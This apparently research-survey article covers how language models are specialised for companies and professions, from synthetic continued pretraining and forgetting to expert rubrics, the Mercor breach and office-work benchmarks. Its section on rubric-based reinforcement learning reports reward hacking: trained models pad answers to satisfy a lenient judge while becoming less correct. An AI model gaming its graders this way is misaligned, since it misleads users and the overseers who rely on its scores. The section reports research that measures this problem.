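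Documents help most when they already contain the answer, but no article explains what a newly sequenced piece of DNA does. A model has to learn the patterns from examples or use a tool that compares the sequence with known ones. Ying and colleagues combined these approaches. They had an AI agent analyse sequences with biological tools and databases, then used its findings to train smaller models to work without the tools. During training, the model wrote its own answer while a second copy, which could see the agent's evidence, guided it token by token.

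This specialised training, on about 10,000 records, raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, from 6.1 to 39.2 on finding promoters. Its explanations also improved, with recall of relevant evidence rising from 9.6% to 25.7%. On five of the six tasks, it then predicted better than a 397-billion-parameter model of the same family that had not received this training. On the sixth, predicting what an enzyme does, its score rose only from 0.9 to 1.8, while SciReasoner, a model built for scientific reasoning, scored 77.4.

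## Teaching a model from a small set of documents

Intern-S1's developers could draw on trillions of tokens of published science, but a manufacturer, a law firm or a small branch of engineering may have only a few million words of its own, in manuals, reports and contracts. That is very little by the standards of continued pretraining. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists eight earlier projects that adapted models to medicine, law, mathematics or programming, the smallest of which used almost 15 billion tokens. The paper's own test collection had 1.3 million tokens.

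Retrieval can supply passages from a small set of documents when someone asks a question. Training is meant to store the knowledge in the model's parameters instead, so that the model can use it without the text in its context.

### Why rereading teaches so little

A model in pretraining learns to predict the next token, so when a sentence appears only once, the model mainly learns how that sentence continues. Suppose a company manual says that the Leeds depot handles frozen goods. After training on the manual, a model may complete the sentence correctly but fail to answer which depot handles frozen goods. Researchers call one form of this failure the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot work out that B is A.

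According to Yang and colleagues, a model needs hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. This is less of a problem for well-known subjects, because people have written about them in many ways. The web covers linear algebra in lecture notes, forum discussions and working code, while a rule about frozen goods may appear in one paragraph of one manual.

Further passes over the same text don't supply that variety. The researchers tested this with 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose texts range from science fiction to journalism. They trained Llama 3 8B on the texts, adjusting the number of passes and the amount of general text mixed in, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions closed-book, meaning without the texts. It scored below the 39.5% it had achieved before this training (guessing would give 25%). They suspect that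 heavy training on a narrow collection damaged the model's general English while teaching it few facts.

### EntiGraph

Their solution was to have another language model expand the collection first, and then to continue pretraining on the expanded version. They called this synthetic continued pretraining. The algorithm that does the expanding, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. The writing model reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, places and concepts.
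2. The program picks two or three entities from the list, and the writing model describes how they are related in the document. The program repeats this for many combinations.

The variety comes from combining entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each requires a different piece of writing. Asking only for paraphrases produces much the same content every time.

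EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo to turn the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many. Training Llama 3 8B on this synthetic text raised its closed-book accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Without that training, the model scored 60.4% when it could search the original texts at question time, so training gave about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Combining training and retrieval raised accuracy to 62.6%.

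Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. Each doubling added about the same number of points, so going from 200 to 400 million tokens helped about as much as going from 10 to 20 million but required twenty times as much additional text. Paraphrases improved accuracy much more slowly, and the researchers stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

Yang and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain how rewriting can help without adding facts. In it, entities are points, each relation stated in the source is a link, and training only memorises links. If the source links A to B in one chapter and B to C in another, a model trained on the source learns those two links but not the one between A and C. When EntiGraph picks A and C, the writing model infers the link between them and writes it down, so that training can memorise it.

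Eventually the trained model has learned every pair of entities that some chain of links connects, and no others. For a large random network, the share of such pairs is (1 − *ρ*)², where *ρ* is the smallest solution of *ρ* = e<sup>*λ*(*ρ* − 1)</sup> and *λ* is the average number of links leading out of each entity. One simulation has 100 entities and a source that states 3% of the possible relations, so *λ* = 3, *ρ* ≈ 0.06 and the share is about 88%. The trained model never learns the other 12%, however much text the writing model produces. The mathematical model also predicts that accuracy rises quickly at first, then roughly logarithmically, and finally levels off. The experiment seems to have stopped in the middle phase.

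GPT-4 wrote the text used to train Llama, so Llama might have learned from GPT-4 and not from the books. Yang and colleagues reply that GPT-4 itself scored only 51.3% closed-book, less than the model it had helped to train. That rules out GPT-4's prior knowledge of the stories as the explanation. Llama may still have benefited from GPT-4's reading comprehension, because GPT-4 was given each text while writing, and it answers 86.1% of the questions correctly when it has the text. A firm with a weaker writing model might therefore get less out of the method.

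### Active Reading

Lin, Berges and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, introduced Active Reading in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025). The model first proposes strategies for studying a particular document, such as making a timeline for a historical period or an analogy for a difficult concept. It then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the results become the training text.

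They compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words for each synthetic method. SimpleWikiQA contains obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, and FinanceBench contains questions about companies' financial filings. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
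|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, no knowledge of the test | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| No training, right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Repetition did help a little here. The SimpleWikiQA result probably overstates how well every method teaches new facts, because Llama had already seen Wikipedia several times in pretraining, and the methods may have improved its recall more than they taught it anything new. A company's private documents are more like the financial filings, where Active Reading did much worse than a model with the right document in its prompt, especially on questions that required reasoning as well as recall.

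Recall also fell sharply when Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to the training set, up to sixteen times the original number. They fixed this by mixing in much more general text and raising the learning rate (how much each step changes the parameters) thirtyfold. With enough general text, the model recovered both its general knowledge and its recall of the original articles. When they applied the method to all of Wikipedia and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion generated tokens, it beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on factual questions.

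### The methods of 2026

Later work suggests that the amount and variety of the synthetic text matter more than how sophisticated the procedure for writing it is. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the elaborate procedures with seven fixed prompts, which ask for such things as a mind map, a case study or a discussion between two readers. On QuALITY, again with 455 million synthetic tokens, the SPA model scored 57.0%, compared with 56.2% for EntiGraph and 51.8% for Active Reading. The lead over EntiGraph is too small to mean much. In another test, removing the prompts one at a time moved accuracy up or down by one to three points with no clear pattern, which suggests considerable random variation. Matching EntiGraph is still notable, because SPA's text was written by a cheaper model that did worse than EntiGraph's in a separate comparison.

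They also found that a model can sometimes write its own training text. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote 200 Wikipedia passages into 4,000 times as much text. Training on this text raised its closed-book accuracy from 31.3% to 91.3%, almost exactly its score with the passages in view. Training on plain paraphrases gave 86.9%. The questions ask for short facts that the passages state outright, so a model needs much less skill to write training text for them than for questions about what an author thinks.

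SEAL, one of the comparison methods, uses reinforcement learning to train the writing model to produce text that raises the other model's test scores. It did best when there was little synthetic text, but stopped improving at 74.2% because its output had become repetitive.

Until recently, these methods did not beat a good retrieval system. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used four existing methods to expand QuALITY to up to 700 million tokens, and each levelled off below retrieval. When they instead trained on equal amounts of synthetic documents and synthetic questions with explained answers, accuracy kept rising. They suggest that documents mainly teach facts, while questions mainly teach the model to recall facts from its parameters. In support of this, they found that adding questions about medical records to documents about the QuALITY stories worked better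 than the documents alone.

Their final version also tied each synthetic document to a particular question, to make the topics more varied. With it, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.2% closed-book, against 65.3% for the same model using retrieval without training on the documents. Across two models and three collections, training beat retrieval in five of six cases. Combining them worked better still. On LongHealth, a set of medical records, Llama scored 70.0% with retrieval, 71.2% with training and 80.3% with both. A firm that already has a search system can therefore still gain from training.

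Larger models need less text. By their estimate, a 14-billion-parameter model needs about 100 times the original amount of text to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs about 800 times. The process takes little computing time. They estimate 18.5 hours on a single H100 processor for their largest run, assuming the processor always works at its maximum speed.

There is less evidence from real companies. *How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge?* (2026) describes a model for a business's internal workflow. Fine-tuning alone raised its closed-book score from 56.9 to 60.4, and continued pretraining followed by fine-tuning raised it to 68.3. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) found no clear benefit from EntiGraph-style text on a collection of 15 documents. Adding it to already clean training data changed accuracy from 84.0% to 82.1%, a difference within random variation.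 Cleaning the data, partly by removing trivia and duplicates, had raised accuracy by 28 points.

### What rewriting cannot add

The limit in EntiGraph's mathematical model applies to all these methods. If a fact doesn't follow from the documents, it can reach the training text only through the writing model's own knowledge. That knowledge may add useful background on corporate tax, but anything the writing model adds about a private company's suppliers is a guess. Training then teaches the guess as fact, possibly through hundreds of repetitions.

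Researchers mainly use instructions to keep the writing model from introducing errors. Tang and colleagues, for example, tell it to keep strictly to the source. Yang and colleagues checked some of the synthetic text for a few books by hand and found no errors, but they warn that a complex research paper might produce more. An expert collection is likely to contain many such papers. Faithful rewriting also multiplies any mistakes and outdated rules in the originals.

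Rewriting documents also cannot supply judgement that experts have never written down. A writing model can produce a hundred case studies from a pricing manual, but they will all apply the manual's discount table, even where an experienced salesperson would ignore it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that has learned a company's documents is a specialised generalist only if it can still do everything else, and nothing in the new text trains it to keep those other abilities. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites studies in which later training harmed language models' reasoning, reading comprehension and ability to follow instructions. The experiments on recall don't show how serious this loss is. Han and colleagues, for example, mixed in 10% general text as a precaution but left a fuller study of forgetting to future work.

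Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, measured how well a model learned the lab's internal documents and how well it still followed instructions. The lab wanted an assistant that could do both. It started with Qwen3-8B, whose answers about the company were only guesses, and trained it on different mixtures of the documents and ordinary chat.

| Training | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
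|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The standard remedy for forgetting is to mix in older or more general data, which is called replay. Qwen3's original training data is not public, so the lab had Qwen3-8B answer a broad set of chat prompts and mixed in those answers. When chat data made up 30% of the mix, the model kept most of its ability to follow instructions but learned less about the company. No mixture preserved the full 85% on instruction following. The lab also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, but that model learned less and still lost some of its earlier ability.

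Even 100% chat data caused some loss, which is surprising because the model wrote the answers itself. In a separate test, the lab trained Qwen3-32B on its own unedited answers, and the model's ability to follow instructions declined. The lab's likely explanation is that any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so training on the batch shifts the model a little. The remaining answers, which came from the model before the shift, then no longer quite match its behaviour, and the errors accumulate.

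On-policy distillation avoids this by using fresh answers throughout. The student, the model being trained, writes an answer, and a second model, the teacher, scores every token in it. The penalty for a token is ln *p*<sub>student</sub> − ln *p*<sub>teacher</sub>, where each *p* is the probability that model gave the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. Reinforcement learning then makes heavily penalised tokens less likely. The student learns much faster than it would from an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, because it gets a score for every token instead of one for the whole answer.

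Here the teacher was the original Qwen3-8B, before it was trained on any company documents. Distillation on chat prompts brought instruction-following back to 83%. It also raised the score on company questions from 36% to 41%, although this stage used no company documents. The student had presumably stored some facts that it was not using in its answers. The experiment covered one small model and one test of general ability, and even the best version answered fewer than half of the company questions correctly. The method also needs a teacher that still has the lost ability, which is easy if the developer has kept the old model.

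Merging the old and new models' parameters is a way to recover lost abilities that takes less computation. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) combines synthetic text, question-and-answer training and a final merge with the original model. This raised accuracy on questions about the documents by an average of 3.6 percentage points and scores on general tests by 12.1, compared with plain fine-tuning.

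Other researchers use the model as its own teacher while it learns. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a copy of the model with an expert's example in its prompt, and the student learns to answer as well as the teacher without seeing the example. The paper found that models trained this way learned new tasks better than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot much less. Two later papers qualify this. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) found that models still learned the most from ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks, but retained more with self-distillation for a given amount of learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that a related method made five models worse at long chains of reasoning.

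Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that ordinary reinforcement learning also causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on fixed examples. A plausible reason is that it makes the good answers a model already gives more common, which requires less change to the rest of the model's behaviour. But this makes it a poor way to teach documents, because it can't reward an answer the model doesn't produce, and a model that has never read the manual will almost never name the right depot. Thinking Machines Lab therefore used documents to teach the facts and kept on-policy methods for repairing behaviour.

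### Dividing the training budget

Replay leaves the developer to decide how much of the training should go to general text. Trying every mixture at full size is expensive, so researchers run small experiments, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict larger runs. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, proposed this data-mixture law for continued pretraining:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B* *r*<sup>*η*</sup>/*D*<sup>*β*</sup> + *C*/(*r* + *ε*)<sup>*γ*</sup>

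*L* is the loss, the average penalty −ln *p* on text that the model has not trained on. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *r* is the share of those tokens that come from the kind of text being tested. The other letters are constants that the experiments determine. A developer fits the formula twice, once for loss on domain text and once for loss on general text. Raising the domain share lowers the loss on domain text but raises it on general text.

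In their main example, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trains on 10 billion tokens of chemistry and general text. Its general loss starts at 2.860, and the developer will accept an increase of at most 3%, to 2.946. The formula gives 92.4%, or 9.24 billion tokens, as the largest share of chemistry that stays within this limit. When the researchers ran the experiment, the general loss was 2.945, just inside the limit.

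The 3% rise in loss, from 2.860 to 2.946, means that the typical probability of the correct token fell from 5.7% to 5.3%, a relative drop of about 8%. This doesn't show which abilities have suffered. Loss on general text could rise by this much because the model had become slightly worse at everything or much worse at following instructions.

The chemistry example also assumes that the developer has 9 billion tokens of chemistry text without repeats. With a small collection, a developer can reach a high domain share only by repeating documents, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) notes that earlier laws leave out the stage at which heavy repetition makes a model worse even in its own domain. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied that stage in more than 2,000 training runs. The number of passes over the scarce text, not its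 share of the mixture, determined when the damage began. The usual advice is to stop at about four passes when there is no other text, but scarce text mixed with plenty of fresh general text remained useful for 15 to 20 passes.

A firm with 3 million words of documents has roughly 4 million tokens of text. If those documents took up the same share of the 10-billion-token budget as the domain text did in the chemistry example, the model would go through them about 2,300 times. Twenty passes would use 80 million tokens, or only 0.8% of the budget. If the firm first expanded its documents 350-fold, as EntiGraph did, it would have 1.4 billion tokens. Using each synthetic document once would fill 14% of the budget and leave 8.6 billion tokens for general text.

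These figures are only a starting point, because Sedova and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and larger models began to overfit after fewer passes. When the researchers varied how strictly they selected the scarce text, a broader selection of slightly lower quality eventually beat many passes over the best 1%. A firm with too few manuals might therefore do better to add its suppliers' manuals than to train on its own for a thirtieth time.

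## Paying experts for their judgement

AI developers pay doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals for the judgement that documents lack. These experts, hired through firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, write difficult tasks and rubrics for marking the answers, and build simulated workplaces for training models.

Few jobs outside programming come with a verifiable reward. AI developers responded by having professionals define what counts as good work, according to 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026).

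Existing records are a poor substitute for experts' judgement. A law firm's file contains the finished contract, but not the mistakes a weaker lawyer would have made or the reason for choosing one clause over another. Most firms won't share such files anyway. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, describes an alternative. Lawyers from leading firms write a scenario based on a real project and outline the emails and files that would go with it, and AI models help to fill them in. The client's documents stay at the firm, but only the lawyer's discretion keeps the client's secrets out of the scenario.

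### Simulated workplaces

A simulated workplace contains a fictional company's files and messages, working copies of office software, and tasks with rubrics. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Surge AI built around an online shop for computer parts. It has over 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and stock levels, and 23 tools for searching or changing them.

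One task was to find all the November orders for a product, using a search tool that returned at most ten results at a time. GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and treated them as the full list. An experienced employee would suspect that a search returning exactly the maximum had left out some results, but few manuals mention this. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met every criterion on 30.8% of the tasks.

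### Money and hours

There are no reliable statistics on the trade. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from late 2025, gives rough estimates from investors and insiders that the trade was worth over $10 billion that year, with most of the money coming from about five companies. Barber and Denain, who gathered information from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on simulated environments over the next year. That is small compared with the cost of computing, which they put at about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

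Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and was worth $10 billion two years later. It told reporters that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, and Foody says experts worked a total of 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. If both figures are right, each professional worked about six hours a week on average, which suggests that many contractors do this work alongside another job.

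Advertised pay varies widely. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that AI training listings offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. Investment researchers at Contrary Research found that Surge's subsidiary Data Annotation was offering $25 to $50 for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance.

Most tasks sell for between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain. They also cite an estimate that training on a single task costs about $2,400 in computing, so a faulty task can waste more money on computing than it cost to write.

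### Contractors and the Mercor breach

High hourly rates don't guarantee a steady income. 凤凰网 reports that a content marketer it calls Katya lost her work to AI and accepted a job with Mercor. She had to install monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Contractors have also challenged their legal status. Contrary Research mentions a lawsuit accusing Surge of wrongly classifying its workers as independent contractors, a status that spares a company the cost of benefits and paid leave.

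In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor's data through a poisoned update to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to language models. Meta then paused its work with Mercor, as TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported. The exposed data included contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

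By late April contractors had filed at least seven class actions. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, a Wall Street Journal report (Bindley, 2026), describes allegations beyond the breach. The plaintiffs say that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded job interviews to train AI, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. If the last claim is true, developers obtained through the people they hired some of the confidential records they could not buy.

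### From rubric to reward

To train on a rubric, a developer has a second language model, the judge, read each response and mark every criterion as met or missed. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

*r* = Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*c*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9.

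One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but correcting too fast can cause harm, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq. Suppose one response explains all of this clearly but then recommends 390 mEq, half the full amount, while another just says "about 150 mEq".

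| Criterion | Weight | Detailed response, 390 mEq | Short response, 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Missed |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Missed | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Met | Missed |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | Met | Missed |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Missed |
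| Explains what the base deficit means | 0.3 | Met | Missed |
| Does not give the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | 5.3 | 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81 | 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36 |

The detailed response recommends 2.6 times the reference dose and receives more than twice the reward of the other response. Gunjal and colleagues had the model write 16 responses to each question. If these two were among the 16, training would favour the wrong dose.

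A developer could reward only responses that meet every essential criterion. The detailed response would then score zero, but so might all 16 attempts at a hard question, and the model would learn nothing from them. Mehta and colleagues reported strict passes as their result but rewarded partial success in training.

### What "Rubrics as Rewards" found

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics for both sets from reference answers. In the most successful version, the judge read the rubric but gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, so it could in principle treat a wrong dose as decisive. Compared with training on a judge's marks without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors,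 and of 7% on the science questions of GPQA.

A smaller experiment compared different ways to use experts' work, with 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall marks | 23.9% |
| A judge's marks after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
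| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The last two rows are a problem for companies that sell rubrics, because if a model can turn an expert's answer into a rubric as good as a doctor's, developers need to pay only for the answer. But the model being trained here was small, and a much stronger one wrote its rubrics. Foody argues that the strongest models can't reliably write criteria for their own mistakes, and might get half of them wrong. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he concedes that a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes, which is consistent with this experiment.

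### Models that learn to exploit the rubric

In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what it scores highly. The GPQA gains don't have this problem because the questions have known answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a later Scale AI team that included several of the same researchers, investigated this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three rejected 39% of these judgements in medicine at first and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

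The judge made the same kinds of mistake throughout. When a criterion required two things, it often accepted a response that contained just one. It also gave credit for claims that a response only implied, or for a passage on roughly the right topic. Training with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the rejected share to between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. When the three strong models compared medical answers, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts if they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% if they didn't. After training, completeness had risen by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

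The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain. Experts can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than all the ways it might mislead, so the model learns to add more content.

The evidence is limited because all the graders were models, which may simply favour shorter answers, and the researchers trained each version only once. An automated process also wrote the training rubrics. HealthBench's doctors gave inclusion less weight, about 76% of the total, so expert rubrics may be less vulnerable to padding.

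Researchers have since tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that ordinary rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score for covering the necessary content from 26.6 to 32.1, but cut its score for appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With a redesigned rubric, appropriateness fell only to 36.8.

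### Tasks that still defeat the model

A model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. The people Barber and Denain spoke to therefore wanted tasks with a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As models improve, experts find it harder to write tasks that stay below that upper limit.

The Information reported in 2025 on a linguist who was helping to train OpenAI's models. He had found three or four tasks a week that o3 couldn't do, but only one or two that GPT-5 couldn't. If he worked 40 hours a week, each task took him 10 to 13 hours to find for o3 and 20 to 40 for GPT-5, so the labour cost of each task had roughly doubled or tripled. He is one person in one field, and linguistics may be unusually easy for a language model.

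Scores on office work suggest that the problem is wider. Mercor's experts wrote a set of tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and *APEX-Agents* (2026) reported in January that the best model passed 24.0% of them on the first attempt. Late in the year, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84.2% on Mercor's leaderboard. The comparison is rough because the company has revised the set and halved it to 240 tasks, but few of the original tasks can still be difficult for the best models.

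Foody expects the trade to move to tasks that take a person 100 or 1,000 hours, and to tasks that involve dealing with colleagues. At $150 an hour, the rate he uses as an example, a 100-hour task would cost $15,000 in wages, more than the $10,000 he gives as the top of Mercor's current price range. Choosing tasks because models fail them also affects what the models learn. Epoch AI notes that reviewers used language models to make Mercor's tasks harder, and that it is unclear how unrepresentative of real work this made the tasks.

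### Whether the training helps in other professions

At these prices, it matters whether a banker's tasks also make a model better at medicine. Mercor tested this with its own data in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026). A model trained only on law, consulting and finance tasks improved from 52.5% to 58.2% on a separate test of professional reasoning. It gained most in medicine and law, while its finance score fell slightly. On GDPval, a test of office work in 44 occupations, the share of its work that graders rated as good as or better than an expert's rose from 55.0% to 62.7% in a single run.

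Robinson attributes the medical gains to better habits. When asked for a diagnostic write-up, the original model left out which veins to scan and recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies. The trained model included both details, which a doctor would want. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that a rubric also rewards detail for its own sake, and this test doesn't distinguish careful work from work that only looks thorough.

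Repairing the rubrics seems to improve transfer to other fields. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on medical tasks and tested it on a hard set of law and finance questions. The model gained 1.2 points when trained with the original rubrics and 6.6 points (7.4 in finance and 5.6 in law) when trained with rubrics repaired to remove exploits. If the improvement had come only from exploiting loopholes, closing them should have reduced it.

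Tests that don't use rubrics give firmer evidence, though mainly about using software. After training on 1,000 tasks from the simulated computer shop, Mehta and colleagues' model improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks there. It also gained 7.4 points on an outside test of retail customer service and 6.8 on long tasks across many applications. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) found that training on 1,928 office tasks made two models better at command-line tasks but didn't change their scores on difficult academic questions.

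*QUBRIC* (2026) helps to explain the pattern. Its models improved on a Chinese law test without any legal training data. They improved most at giving advice and writing open-ended answers, and least where marks depended on recalling statutes and facts. The models had learned to reason in a more structured way, but had learned little law. A developer who wants a legal expert can therefore teach a model some of the reasoning with tasks from other professions, but still needs legal documents or lawyers to teach it the law.

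## GDPval and DAYJOB: is office work at expert level?

Experts' tasks and rubrics are used to test AI models as well as train them. Two tests of office work, published a year apart, gave very different results. On OpenAI's GDPval, the leading model's work was at least as good as a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons by April 2026. On Surge AI's DAYJOB, the best model in September 2026 met every requirement in about a quarter of its attempts.

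### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and real estate. The OpenAI team chose the occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it considered only occupations that people do mostly on a computer and picked those with the highest total wages.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. One task, shown on the leaderboard Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, is to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The request lists what each of the five musicians plays and needs to hear. It also specifies the page layout, the labels and the direction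 in which to number the loudspeakers.

To grade a model, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by the original professional. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used these for its results. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

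Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models at launch, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Counting ties can raise a score substantially, since a model that won 30% of its comparisons and tied another 18% would score 48% with ties and 30% without. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both figures. Appearance also affected the results. Claude's strength was layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of its formatting.

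The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### How often the graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's. They measured agreement between two graders with scores *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> as 1 − |*H*<sub>1</sub> − *H*<sub>2</sub>|, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders chose a winner by tossing a coin.

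Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work graders could easily distinguish from a professional's, so it must have been below average for some of the stronger ones. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects taste, since graders considered style and structure as well as correctness.

Disagreement between graders also limits the score a model can get. Suppose there are no ties and each grader picks the better piece of work with probability *a*. Two graders then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which equals 0.71 when *a* is about 0.82. On these assumptions, a model whose work was always better would win only about 82% of comparisons. A higher score would require ties, or a lead so obvious that graders disagreed less often.

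### Results since the launch

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did not specify who graded the work. This matters because OpenAI also has an automated grader, built on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time on average but less often when grading OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this lower agreement with earlier findings that models tend to favour their own answers.

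OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gives ratings from the testing company Artificial Analysis instead of wins and ties. The evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval result.

Artificial Analysis gives models the 220 public tasks and has a panel of AI judges compare their work. It converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>). Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1,866, but two models from Meta and Moonshot AI were within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error. Artificial Analysis sets a DeepSeek model at 1,600 to fix the scale, so Claude Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with that model. Its rating doesn't show how it compares with a professional.

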